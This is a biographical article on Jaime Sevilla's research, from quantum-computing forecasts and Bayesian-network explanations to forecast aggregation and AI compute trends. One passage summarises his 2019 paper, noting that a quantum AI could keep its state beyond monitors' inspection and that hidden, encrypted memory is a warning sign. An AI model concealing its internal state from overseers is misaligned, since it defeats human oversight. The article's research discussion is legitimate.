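# Jaime Sevilla: from research on explainable AI to leading Epoch AI

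## Studies in Madrid and early research posts

Jaime Sevilla Molina is a Spanish researcher who studies how fast artificial intelligence is advancing and what drives its progress. He is chief executive of Epoch AI, a research institute he co-founded in 2022 and initially led as director.

Several terms recur in Sevilla's work. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables connected by arrows, with tables of probabilities that show how each variable depends on those pointing to it. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. AI forecasting uses data and models to estimate when AI will reach given abilities and what effects that will have. Transformative AI is AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Much of Sevilla's early work took place within effective altruism, a community of people who try to work out, using evidence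 and argument, how to do the most good with their money and careers.

### Mathematics, computers and gamma rays

Sevilla grew up in Torrejón de Ardoz, an industrial suburb of Madrid, and completed a five-year double degree in mathematics and computer engineering at the Complutense University of Madrid in 2019. In his first year, he returned to his old high school to give a talk on rationality and artificial intelligence, which Pablo Villalobos attended as a student. In a profile for TIME, Henshall (2024) recounts the talk and traces the beginnings of Epoch AI to it, because Villalobos later became the institute's first "volunteer-employee".

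Sevilla already planned a career in the subject of the talk. His undergraduate profile on the community site of the software company Wolfram describes him as a future researcher in "Safe Artificial Intelligence". By then he had been a summer fellow of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that works on the theory of keeping advanced AI under control. The interests he listed were mostly theoretical: logic, computability, complexity and probability. He came to work with large amounts of data through astronomy.

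In 2018 and 2019 he was a research intern in the university's high-energy physics group, which took part in an international programme on Cherenkov telescopes. These telescopes indirectly observe gamma rays, the most energetic photons that stars and black holes produce. When a gamma ray enters the atmosphere, it sets off a shower of particles that gives off a very short flash of light, which the telescope's camera records as a rough ellipse. Astronomers use the ellipse to infer what kind of particle caused the shower, its energy and the direction it came from. The kind of particle matters most, because ordinary cosmic rays also set off showers, far more often than gamma rays do.

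CTLearn is a software package for training neural networks to do this reconstruction. The CV on Sevilla's website lists it as the notable contribution of his degree and describes his part as building deep learning models for "background suppression", which means filtering out the cosmic rays. The older way of sorting events reduces each image to a few numbers describing its shape. A neural network can instead use everything the camera recorded, including how much light each pixel caught and when. Grolleron, Plard and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning for Cherenkov Astronomy*, see the most promise for this approach at low energies. Physicists can also simulate showers to produce as many labelled training examples as they need.

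*Extracting gamma-ray information from images with convolutional neural network methods* (Mangano, Delgado and colleagues, 2018) reported encouraging results in separating gamma rays from background, but the weak point was again simulation, since the team trained and tested its networks on simulated images. *First Full-Event Reconstruction from Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescope Real Data* reported the first full reconstruction of real telescope events by deep learning in 2021, after Sevilla had left the field.

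### Oxford and Cambridge

Sevilla spent the summer of 2019 at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a multidisciplinary group at Oxford University that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005. His CV does not list the post. The date comes from an August 2019 paper that he signed as "FHI summer research fellow" and wrote with Pablo Moreno, a doctoral student in quantum computing at the Complutense.

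The question Sevilla and Moreno (2019), in *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence alignment research*, took up was a practical one: do people working on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend, need to understand quantum computers? Their answer was mostly no. They reduced the physics to three rules of thumb:

- A quantum computer is at most exponentially faster than a classical one, and the usual gain is only quadratic.
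- Nobody can efficiently read its internal state while it runs, because measuring the state destroys part of it.
- It cannot act on the outside world without losing some of its quantum character.

They drew their main argument from the first rule. Quantum computing had so far sped up the solution of precisely stated problems, but they knew of no case where it had helped to state one. In their view, alignment still had no agreed formal statement of the whole problem, so researchers could treat a quantum computer as a very fast black box. They added that nobody should call a design for a safe agent safe if it fails once the agent gets exponentially more computing power.

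The second rule makes it harder to monitor an AI by looking inside it. A classical agent that starts encrypting its working memory for no reason looks suspicious, but a quantum agent may keep information in a superposition simply because that is how it gets its speed. Sevilla and Moreno listed four areas of oversight research where such points might matter, but set them aside because most alignment work at the time was about designing the right incentives. Their conclusion therefore depends on the research agendas of 2019, and a field that relied more on watching systems as they run would have to give the exceptions more weight. Sevilla and Moreno described the paper as exploratory.

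Also in 2019, Sevilla became a research affiliate of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats to human survival. CSER's page about him lists technological forecasting as his past work there. The best example of that work has the centre's name on its first page.

### When will quantum computers break encryption?

In *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing* (2020), Sevilla and Jess Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research in California, wanted to replace expert guesses about quantum computers with a trend. They compiled a table of 52 quantum computers from 2003 to 2020, using figures from journal articles and company blogs. For each computer they recorded the number of physical qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits), and for 40 of them they also recorded how often an operation on two qubits goes wrong.

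Neither number means much alone, since a large machine that errs constantly is useless. Error correction gets round the problem by making many unreliable physical qubits imitate one reliable "logical" qubit. Sevilla and Riedel therefore defined an index, the generalized logical qubit, which is the number of physical qubits multiplied by an overhead factor:

f = [4 · log(√10 · p / 10⁻¹⁸) / log(10⁻² / p) + 1]⁻²

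Here p is the two-qubit error rate, 10⁻² is the threshold p must stay below for error correction to work, and 10⁻¹⁸ is the error rate they accept in the logical qubit. If p is 10⁻³, the bracket comes to 63, and one logical qubit requires 63², or about 4,000, physical qubits. An index of 1 stood for proof-of-concept fault tolerance, and about 4,100 stood for a machine able to break RSA-2048, a widely used encryption scheme.

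Only 12 machines in the table had error rates low enough for the index to be defined, too few to extrapolate from. The authors therefore extrapolated qubit count and error rate separately. From 39 data points on superconducting machines, they kept those that set a new record on either measure, fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each series, and combined the two lines to project the index. To test how much the result depended on particular machines, they randomly resampled the dataset 1,000 times and repeated the fit each time.

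The model gives a median date of early 2030 for fault tolerance, with a 90% confidence range of early 2026 to early 2033. For quantum computers cracking RSA-2048, the median is early 2050 and the range is mid-2039 to mid-2058. Experts in a survey cited in the paper expected this sooner, with half of them considering it likely or highly likely by 2035.

Sevilla and Riedel did not adopt these ranges as their own beliefs, but they meant the early ends to be taken more seriously than the medians. They thought the model was optimistic because it follows only record-holders, assumes exponential progress will continue, and ignores a possible trade-off between having more qubits and making fewer errors. This trade-off was clear across all technologies but much weaker among superconducting machines. They argued that anyone predicting an earlier date has to explain why progress will speed up.

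The forecast rests on 39 data points, and its early end moved much closer when the researchers dropped everything before 2014. They also tested the method by hiding recent years and predicting them, and 9 of 10 results fell inside the 90% range. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the range could be wide enough to make a miss unlikely. With data up to 2017, for example, the range for 2019 ran from zero to about 0.027, and the true value was 0.006.

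By 2026, only the first milestone can be checked. Google's Willow chip, announced in December 2024, had 105 superconducting qubits and a two-qubit error rate of roughly 0.3%. By the formula, that is less than a hundredth of a generalized logical qubit, so reaching 1 before 2026 would have taken a hundredfold jump in a year. Quantum hardware was still well short of that at the start of 2026, so the paper's caution was right by its own index. But the paper also describes the milestone as proof-of-concept error correction, and on that looser reading it was a little too cautious, because Google used Willow to show that adding physical qubits to a logical qubit made its errors rarer. That logical qubit still failed about once in 700 cycles, far above the 10⁻¹⁸ in the formula.

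The model behind the RSA-2048 dates holds the size of the task fixed, at what works out to about 16 million physical qubits with an error rate of one in a thousand. In 2025 Craig Gidney of Google estimated that fewer than a million such qubits would be enough. Better algorithms bring the dates forward even if hardware improves only as fast as Sevilla and Riedel projected.

By Sevilla's account, the pair submitted the paper four times and received three desk rejections, in which an editor declines without sending the work to reviewers, and one very unfavourable review. He still thought well of it and said that quantum computing researchers had received it relatively well. A companion piece, *Assessing the impact of quantum cryptanalysis* (2020), was also rejected, for not fitting the journal's topic, and Sevilla posted it online because he did not think it important enough to keep trying to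 publish it. The work involved collecting the specifications of machines from scattered publications, plotting them against time, and extrapolating while showing the uncertainty. Sevilla would soon apply the same approach to AI models.

### Checking seven papers for a book

Around the time he began his doctorate at Aberdeen in 2020, Sevilla finished checking seven econometric papers for the Forethought Foundation, which supported the philosopher William MacAskill's research. MacAskill was thinking of citing them in *What We Owe the Future*, a book he was writing about how present actions shape the long-term future. The papers were about intergenerational persistence, the idea that events and values of the distant past still show in people's descendants. One of them links the African slave trades to mistrust today.

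His summary, *Persistence* (2021), sets out what a convincing study would need. The study should first find a correlation that holds under different sets of controls. It should then use a natural experiment, in which chance or geography exposed some places to an event and spared others, to show that the event was the cause. Finally, it should look for the same difference among the children of immigrants. These children live under a new country's institutions, so if the difference still appears, their parents probably passed it down.

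Sevilla reran the papers' analyses and extended them. He found that, on average, a difference of one standard deviation in the historical event was associated with a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations in the modern outcome. For the estimates with a claim to show causation, the average was about 0.11. He called the evidence for long-term causal effects through parentage "moderate", and he could not rule out that some of the correlations were spurious. Neighbouring regions resemble one another in many ways, so old events can correlate with modern attitudes by accident. Sevilla himself called the averages naive. They also deserve some suspicion because the seven papers were candidates for citation in a book, not a random sample of the literature, and papers that find no effect are seldom considered for citation.

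Six days after posting the summary, Sevilla corrected it. He had given weight to a criticism of the slave-trade paper that treated respondents from Benin, Ghana and Nigeria as outliers. Faatima Osman questioned whether it was fair to leave out Nigeria, Africa's most populous country. The three countries made up about a quarter of the sample, and Sevilla wrote that he now trusted the paper more. In a later forum comment, he recommended such reviews to junior researchers because he had found it easy to spot flaws even as an outsider to the field.

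### The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales

In 2021 Sevilla turned from studying risks to persuading governments to plan for them. With Juan García and Ángela María Aristizábal, he started a project on global catastrophic risks, events such as pandemics or nuclear war that could harm people worldwide. Research on the subject was concentrated in Britain and the United States. Sevilla (2021) explained in *Improving the Public Management of Global Catastrophic Risks in Spain* that the founders shared a language and a culture with Spanish civil servants. They interviewed the directors of six organisations in Spain's civil protection system and wrote a report on how the system identifies and ranks risks. These contacts led to a collaboration agreement with Madrid City Hall.

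The seed money came from a donor lottery, in which donors pool their contributions and one of them, drawn at random, decides where the whole sum goes. It paid for a small, mostly Latin American staff. *Introducing the new Riesgos Catastróficos Globales team* (Sevilla, García and colleagues, 2023) presented them in March 2023, when the organisation had three months of funding. Sources therefore differ on the organisation's age. Sevilla's CV gives 2021, the year the project began, while *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG) Recap 2023* (Torres, Ulloa and colleagues, 2023) gives February 2023.

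Neglect was not the only reason to work in Spanish-speaking countries. Argentina and Uruguay could probably feed themselves if soot from a nuclear war blocked the sun, so a plan made there in advance might ease a worldwide famine. Spain was a testing ground for the European Union's regulation of AI. The team planned to write its first report on food security and needed further donations to work on AI rules and disease surveillance. Funding for work outside AI remained scarce, and in April 2025 the organisation made an emergency appeal for support.

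Sevilla was ORCG's interim director at first, and in March 2023 he and García made up the board to which the new staff reported. He no longer runs the organisation. ORCG's review of 2024 refers to García as "our director", although Sevilla's website and Cambridge page, both undated, still list Sevilla as director. He may have stayed on the board after he stopped being director.

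## Doctoral research at Aberdeen: explaining Bayesian networks and combining forecasts

Sevilla began his doctorate in 2020 as part of NL4XAI, a European Union programme to train 11 early-stage researchers in explainable AI, the study of how software can give understandable reasons for its output. *Making it easier for machines to explain their decisions*, the programme's page in the EU's CORDIS research database, links the programme to EU citizens' right to an explanation of decisions that affect them, including those made by AI.

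His main supervisor was Ehud Reiter, a computer scientist who works on natural-language generation, or software that writes text from data. In *Aberdeen PhD*, Reiter (2019) advertised the project, arguing that people have trouble following Bayesian networks because they do not naturally think in probabilities. The doctoral student would develop software that explained these networks as arguments and counter-arguments, or as a story, and find out whether the explanations helped people.

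Sevilla spent the first six months on a different problem, causal inference, or working out from data what causes what. *Explaining data using causal Bayesian networks* (Sevilla, 2020) reviews ways of learning networks whose arrows stand for cause and effect, and proposes studying causal relations one pair of variables at a time. He planned to use "Y-structures", in which two unrelated variables both influence a third, and the third influences a fourth. If the first two reveal nothing more about the fourth once the third is known, a hidden common cause is unlikely to explain the link between the third and fourth.

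With Alexandra Mayn, he turned this into a rule of thumb and applied it to two problems in econometrics. Conference reviewers were very negative about the paper, and Sevilla agreed with them because the idea had not worked. He decided he was not in a good position to take the subject further and moved on to explaining networks. After a year he still had no settled thesis topic and doubted the value of the new work too. He came to think it was worthwhile during a stay at Maastricht University in autumn 2021.

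### From a network to an argument

The tables in a Bayesian network multiply together to give the joint probability of all its variables:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) · … · P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

The parents of a variable are those with arrows pointing to it, and the arrows may not form a loop. A network takes up much less space than a full table of probabilities. For example, ASIA, a textbook network about lung disease, has eight yes-or-no variables. A full table of their combinations would have 256 entries, but the network needs only 18 numbers.

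Evidence can travel along the arrows or against them, so an X-ray result changes the probability of the disease that caused it. A standard algorithm called message passing calculates these changes by sending tables back and forth between neighbouring parts of the network until the numbers stop changing. The user gets a probability but no explanation of how the evidence led to it.

In *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks*, Sevilla (2021) set out to provide that account. His method first rewrites the network as factors, which are tables with one number for each combination of values of some variables. Every probability table becomes a factor, and so does every observation, with a 1 for the observed value and a 0 for the others. The algorithm then traces the paths from the observations to the target, the variable the user is asking about. A factor argument is one of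 these paths, or several joined together.

At each step of a path, the algorithm multiplies the factor by the evidence that reaches it and adds up the results over every variable except Y, the one the step leads to. It then divides by the same sum without the evidence:

effect on Y = (Σ φ · Δ₁ · … · Δₙ) / (Σ φ)

Here φ is the factor and each Δ is a piece of evidence. The division removes what the factor alone would imply about Y, leaving the part that comes from the evidence.

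Suppose 10% of people have a disease, and a test is positive in 90% of the sick and 20% of the healthy. After a positive result, the top sum is 0.9 for "sick" and 0.2 for "healthy". The bottom sum is 1 for both, since everyone tests either positive or negative. The effect is therefore 0.9 to 0.2, which multiplies the odds of disease by 4.5. The odds rise from 1:9 to 1:2, which is a probability of 1/3.

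The strength of an argument is the logarithm of its effect, about 1.5 in this case. A positive strength favours the outcome and a negative one counts against it. If the target has more than two possible values, the formula compares the outcome of interest with the average of the others. Sevilla chose logarithms so that users can weigh independent arguments against each other by adding strengths instead of multiplying odds.

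But not all arguments are independent. Suppose that a burglary and an earthquake each have a probability of 0.1, and that an alarm goes off whenever either happens and at no other time. The alarm then has a probability of 0.19, and hearing it raises the probability of a burglary to 0.1/0.19, or 10/19. If there has also been an earthquake, that explains the alarm, and the probability of a burglary drops back to 0.1. Without the alarm, news of an earthquake would not change the probability of a burglary. Someone who read about the two pieces of evidence separately would therefore wrongly conclude that a burglary was likely.

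To avoid this, Sevilla's algorithm compares the effect of the combined argument with the product of the separate effects. If they differ by more than a set threshold in log-odds, it presents one joint argument. In the burglary case, the formula gives 2 to 1 for the alarm, 1 to 1 for the earthquake and 1 to 1 for both together. The gap is the logarithm of 2, or about 0.69, which is above the threshold of 0.5 that Sevilla used in his main examples, so the algorithm would merge the two arguments.

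The same case exposes a weakness in the formula. Under the formula, the alarm doubles the odds of a burglary, but the correct factor is 10. The formula adds up the cases with and without an earthquake as if they were equally common, which makes an earthquake seem too likely as a rival explanation. The joint argument is exactly right here, but the separate argument for the alarm is far too weak.

The last stage uses fixed templates to put the arguments into words, with "causes" for a step along an arrow and "is evidence that" for a step against one. For a patient with an abnormal X-ray, bronchitis and no tuberculosis, the software produces two arguments for lung cancer. The stronger one goes from the X-ray to some lung disease, and then to cancer because tuberculosis is absent. The weaker one goes from bronchitis to smoking, and then to cancer.

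### Accuracy and size

Sevilla tested the arguments by using them to estimate probabilities and comparing the estimates with those from message passing. He ran 200 random queries on ASIA and 200 on ALARM, a medical network with 37 variables. The average error was 7.8 percentage points on ASIA, compared with 17.2 for a guess made without the evidence, and 8.6 on ALARM, compared with 22.4. But when he measured the error in log-odds, which gives much more weight to differences near 0% and 100%, the arguments' error on ALARM was hardly lower than the guess's, at 2.01 against 2.06.

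He thought the method was significantly better than existing ones, but that this reflected the state of the field more than his own skill. In December 2021 he announced that he was suspending the doctorate. Others developed the method further, mainly Nikolay Babakov, a doctoral student at Santiago de Compostela whom Reiter also helped to supervise. In *Improving Bayesian Networks*, Reiter credits Sevilla with the original ideas and Babakov with substantial development and evaluation. Reiter calls the ideas unpublished, although Sevilla had put a technical paper and the software online.

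In *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (2024), Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues repeated the accuracy test on seven networks with 5 to 37 variables. The average error ranged from 7 to 14 percentage points. The estimates still ranked the queries in nearly the same order as message passing, with a rank correlation of at least 0.92. The method tended to overstate the strength of arguments, and the researchers did not know why. They described the formula for a step's effect as purely heuristic.

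Network size is the more serious limit. The number of possible paths grows factorially with the number of variables, and the number of ways to combine paths grows exponentially on top of that. Even with the algorithm limited to combining two paths at a time, the researchers recommended it only for networks of around 20 variables with fairly simple connections. Networks used in practice can have hundreds of variables, and the users of these larger networks need explanations most.

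### What users thought

The 2024 paper also reports a user study "in the medical domain", which refers to the ASIA network. Sevilla and colleagues recruited 25 people from their own professional network in computer science and engineering, and only two called themselves experienced users of Bayesian networks. The researchers dropped four people who had misunderstood the task or rushed through it. Each participant saw two of three scenarios, with three explanations for each. One explanation gave only the probabilities before and after the evidence. Another, a published method called the incremental explanation, sorted the evidence by whether it supported the change in probability. The third used factor arguments. Participants rated each explanation from 1 to 5 and then chose the one that had helped them most.

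| Explanation | Easy to follow | Helped understanding | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities only | 3.63 | 3.24 | 9 |
| Incremental | 2.93 | 3.15 | 5 |
| Factor arguments | 3.83 | 4.10 | 27 |

Factor arguments had a large and statistically significant lead over both alternatives on understanding, but they were not significantly easier to follow than the bare probabilities. The test behind the 27 choices assumes that each one is independent, but most people chose twice, so the result is somewhat less certain than it looks. The pictures also differed, and the arrows showing the route of the evidence in the factor arguments may explain some of the preference. Some participants complained of too much detail, and the most popular combination was factor arguments with the plain before-and-after probabilities.

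For *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public*, Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín (2025) recruited 124 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. All had at least a technical or community college education, and most knew little about Bayesian networks. After a short lesson and a five-question quiz, each person read about a car accident. In one version, the car had anti-lock brakes but no airbags and the driver's medical costs were about $10,000. These facts raised the network's probability of severe damage to the car from 12.8% to 55.3%. Participants rated this prediction first without an explanation and then with factor arguments. The researchers excluded people who had rushed, given poor answers or scored below four in the quiz, which left 88.

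Most of the 88 participants agreed that the explanation was clear, helped them understand and increased their trust. Babakov and colleagues concluded that explanations significantly improved understanding and trust, but their study design cannot establish this. Participants rated different statements before and after the explanation, and no group saw another kind of explanation. The quiz had also removed many of the people who found the subject hardest.

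Both studies measured whether people felt they understood. Neither tested whether they could predict how the network would respond to new evidence or spot a faulty explanation, so a fluent but misleading one might have scored just as well. Babakov and colleagues acknowledge that people might answer differently if they had to rely on a prediction in a serious situation.

The written comments were more useful for improving the method. Several participants could not see why the software had chosen these paths, or why the text reported a "weak" change when the diagram showed a big one. The text described the effect of a single path, while the diagram showed the combined effect of all the evidence. The adverbs can also make an outcome sound more likely than it is. The 2024 version uses "strongly" for any strength between 1 and 10, so the positive test in the earlier example would make the disease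 "strongly more likely", even though the patient probably does not have it.

### How to combine forecasts

During his doctorate, Sevilla also worked on how to combine several people's probabilities for the same event into one. The usual method is to take the average. In a 2021 forum post, he recommended the geometric mean of the odds instead. This means converting each probability p to odds, p/(1−p), multiplying the odds of all n forecasters, taking the nth root and converting the result back to a probability. It is the same as averaging the log-odds. If one forecaster says 50% and another 99%, the odds are 1 and 99, their geometric mean is about 9.95, and the combined forecast is about 91%. The plain average is 74.5%.

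His main argument rested on a 2014 comparison of methods by Ville Satopää and colleagues, which used 1,300 forecasters and 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds beat both the average and the median. Sevilla gave less weight to a theoretical argument about new evidence. If all the forecasters agree that a piece of news doubles the odds, the geometric mean also doubles, so the result is the same whether they combine their forecasts before or after hearing the news. The plain average does not have this property.

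He also argued that the average ignores information from extreme forecasts. If one person says 10% and a better-informed person says 0.1%, the average is about 5%, and it stays there if the second person says 0.01% instead. The geometric mean falls from 1.04% to 0.33%. The choice matters mainly in such cases. When all the forecasts lie between 10% and 90%, Sevilla found that the two methods usually differ by less than three percentage points.

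Alex Mennen (2021), in *Average probabilities, not log odds*, argued the opposite. Suppose that exactly one of three events, A, B and C, must happen. Three experts each give 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. By symmetry, each event should get 1/3, which is what averaging the probabilities gives. The geometric mean of odds gives each event 32.5%, so the total is less than 100%. Mennen added that the average is right when one expert is reliable and nobody knows which. An unreliable expert can also move the geometric mean as far as they like by giving a sufficiently extreme probability.

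Averaging probabilities can also go wrong when some experts are unreliable. One commenter imagined nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth who says 1 in 10. The average is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket seem well worth buying. Another commenter simulated experts who follow the same stream of news but stop at different times. Those who stop later know more and tend to give more extreme forecasts, and averaging log-odds did better than averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings. Mennen accepted that this was a compelling case. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether people with extreme forecasts usually know more.

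The philosopher Toby Ord objected that the right method depends on what the forecast is for. For example, one expert might give a gamble a 10% chance of paying 500 and another a 0.1% chance, when the alternative is a certain 10. The gamble is worth about 25 if the two probabilities are averaged, but only about 5 if their geometric mean is used. If the second expert said zero, the geometric mean would also be zero, and the gamble would be worth nothing however large the prize. Ord thought this was clearly wrong when the first expert might be right.

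Ord also described a case in which every kind of averaging fails. Three players, A, B and C, each get one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. A and B each look at their own card and give C a 50% chance of winning, which means that neither of them has the king. C is therefore certain to win, but any average of the two forecasts is still 50%.

Sevilla conceded part of this and now recommended the plain average for forecasts that start from mutually exclusive assumptions. He kept the geometric mean for forecasts by people who had each considered everything they knew. He also conceded at first that Mennen's three-event example counted against his method, but later withdrew that concession. Sevilla's *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* (2021) traces the problem to merging B and C into "not A", because how strongly evidence favours A over "not A" depends on how likely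 B and C were initially. A commenter gave the example of a coin that might be fair. Throwing heads is evidence against a fair coin if the only alternative is a coin with two heads, but proves that the coin is fair if the only alternative is a coin with two tails.

Sevilla had made this mistake in his own work on Bayesian networks. For variables with three or more values, he had been reducing each update to "the outcome or not" before combining the updates, and the results were poor. They improved when he combined the full updates first. Mennen was not persuaded that this solved the geometric mean's problem. He attributed the inconsistency to the experts' disagreement about B and C, which the method takes into account only if someone asks about B and C separately.

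### The test on Metaculus

A forum user, Simon M, tested the methods on about 850 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting website, using a logarithmic score that penalises confident mistakes heavily (lower is better). When Simon M weighted recent forecasts more heavily, the geometric mean of odds scored 0.370, the median 0.380 and the arithmetic mean 0.392. Without that weighting, the geometric mean scored 0.409, worse than all three, so favouring recent forecasts mattered more than the choice of formula.

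Another question was whether to push the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%, which forecasters call extremizing. The argument for it is that forecasters may have different evidence. If two experts start at 50% and each finds independent evidence that lowers their estimate to 25%, their evidence together justifies 10%, but both averaging methods give 25%. Sevilla was wary because it is easy to find an adjustment that would have improved past forecasts. Simon M's first attempt, which multiplied the log-odds by 2.5, gave a worse logarithmic score than leaving them unchanged.

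A theorem by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden gave Sevilla a way to choose the adjustment without fitting it to past results. He adapted it as follows:

log O = log B + d · (average of log Oᵢ − log B)

d = n(√(3n² − 3n + 1) − 2) / (n² − n − 1)

O is the combined odds, Oᵢ each forecaster's odds, B the baseline odds and n the number of forecasters. The multiplier d is 1 for a single forecaster, 1.29 for two and about 1.73 for a large group. With even odds as the baseline, the forecasts of 50% and 99% now combine to about 95%. The theorem assumes that each additional forecaster contributes less than the one before. Ord's card game violates this assumption because what A and B know determines the answer only when combined.

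On 899 Metaculus questions, the adjustment improved the logarithmic score of the geometric mean from 0.370 to 0.351. The score reached 0.340 when Sevilla set the baseline to 36%, the share of these questions that had turned out "yes", but he pointed out that a forecaster could not have known this figure in advance. Simon M raised the broader concern that extremizing might work on old questions but not help with new ones, because Metaculus forecasters had been markedly underconfident before 2020 and much less so afterwards. The theorem was also about estimates of quantities, and Sevilla himself extended it to log-odds. Neyman told him the multiplier should ultimately come from data, and Sevilla recommended the formula only tentatively.

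## From a shared dataset to the founding of Epoch AI, 2021 to 2022

During his doctorate, Sevilla also began to study how fast AI models were growing. He told Henshall he was surprised that nobody was systematically analysing recent trends in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. In 2018, OpenAI had already published a trend based on 15 systems, and others had extended it, but the largest of these collections was at most about a third the size of the one Sevilla's group would build.

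Sevilla and Pablo Villalobos, who had attended his school talk years earlier, went through research papers in their spare time and noted the size of each model. With Juan Felipe Cerón, they first looked at parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns during training. Across all areas of AI, the number of parameters had doubled every 18 to 24 months since 2000. In language models, the doubling time dropped to four to eight months sometime between 2016 and 2018.

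By the end of 2021 the group had grown from three people to eight, and it had put its data online for anyone to use. The statistics website Our World in Data asked about the dataset, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, showed one of the group's charts to policymakers in Washington. The dataset's citation for that year lists nine people, six of whom later founded Epoch AI.

### Suspending the doctorate

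Sevilla announced in December 2021 that he was suspending his doctorate to work for Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. He had a one-year contract to develop a model of automation and economic growth with Tom Davidson, a researcher there. They wanted to know whether AI could raise economic output and the extra output could then pay for better AI. Open Philanthropy also agreed to fund the work on AI trends. In return, Sevilla had to give up the European grant that supported his doctorate, which frustrated him, although his supervisors backed the move.

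He planned to take on more contracts for organisations connected with effective altruism if the year went well. He did not mention founding an institute. He later wrote that he had severely underestimated how long the growth model would take and should have worked on it full time.

Sevilla also wanted to live among people working on similar problems, so he accepted a fellowship in the Bahamas funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He praised the programme in a 2022 post. After FTX collapsed that November, he added a note saying that the company had probably committed fraud and that he condemned its leadership's behaviour.

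Accounts of this period differ on the order of events. Henshall originally wrote in the profile that Sevilla paused the doctorate after the group published its findings, but TIME corrected this the next day. In the corrected version, he pauses the doctorate and then calls for volunteers, who become the first Epoch AI team. But in his December 2021 announcement, Sevilla described a group that already had eight members. In an interview for Hear This Idea's *Jaime Sevilla on Trends in Machine Learning*, he also said that the group grew first and the offer from Open Philanthropy came later. Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* also dates the volunteers to 2021 and places the founding after the success of their 2022 paper.

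The volunteers therefore probably came first, followed by the contract, the paper and the institute. Sevilla's CV lists his PhD as "Paused in 2022", which may be when the suspension took effect, though some online directories credit him with completing it. The paper, from February 2022, still gives Aberdeen as his affiliation but names Open Philanthropy as his funder.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

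The group soon moved from parameters to training compute, which it measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Developers often leave this figure out of their papers, so outsiders have to estimate it. OpenAI had outlined two methods in 2018. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues examined them and wrote a practical guide, *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*.

The first method counts operations. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. During training, it must also work out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as many operations again. That makes six in total:

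training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

The shortcut does not work for many image networks because they apply the same parameters to each part of a picture. The researcher has to count connections instead. This is easy to get wrong, and the guide itself contains a mistake. In one example, a layer produces 640,000 outputs from an image, and each output takes about 250 operations, for a total of 160 million. The guide gives about a trillion because it uses the image's dimensions instead of the filter's.

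The second method needs no knowledge of the model's design:

training compute ≈ chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. Chips fall short partly because they wait for data from memory or other chips. If 1,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁴ FLOP per second run for 30 days at 40% utilisation, they perform about 10²³ FLOP.

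The guide, which Epoch AI now hosts, recommends assuming 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks. Marius Hobbhahn, a member of the group, tested this on a single graphics chip and found that most networks reached 30% to 75%. Two measured below 4%, which Hobbhahn attributed to the software miscounting operations.

The number format also matters, because chips calculate faster with less precise numbers. Among chips that researchers commonly used in 2021, the average peak speed was more than five times higher for 16-bit numbers than for 32-bit numbers. If a paper does not state the format, a wrong guess can change the estimate fivefold.

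For a few papers, the group could apply both methods, and the results agreed to within a factor of about two. The group expected most of its estimates to be that accurate, which looks optimistic for some of them. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) mentions that the group often assumed a utilisation of only 10%, which is a third or a quarter of what its own guide recommends. The same error in every year would not affect the estimated growth rate, but using the low figure more in some periods than in others would.

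### Compute Trends Across Three Eras

The group published its main results in February 2022. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the training compute of 123 "milestone" systems dating back to 1952. To qualify, a system had to learn from data, come with experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to be notable, for example because its paper had more than 1,000 citations. Systems from 2020 onwards were too recent to have collected many citations, so the researchers used their own judgement.

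They fitted straight lines to the logarithm of training compute over time. To show the uncertainty, they resampled the data as Sevilla had done for quantum computers, and also multiplied each estimate by a random number between a half and two.

| Trend | Systems | Doubling time | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All systems, 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| Regular-scale systems, 2010 to 2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
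| Large-scale systems, late 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |

The first trend roughly follows Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Sevilla interpreted this to mean that researchers mostly spent the same amount of money on better computers until 2010, and after that also bought more of them. Training compute then grew about fourfold a year. From late 2015, large companies began to train models such as AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, with far more compute than other systems of the time. The difference is 10 to 100 times in the paper's abstract but 100 to 1,000 times in its conclusion.

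OpenAI had found a much shorter doubling time of 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. Epoch AI's summary of the paper suggests that analyses based on that figure overstated the pace by a factor of about two. But when Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to roughly the same years, they got 3.7 months. OpenAI's figure was therefore about right for its period, and the mistake was expecting that pace to continue.

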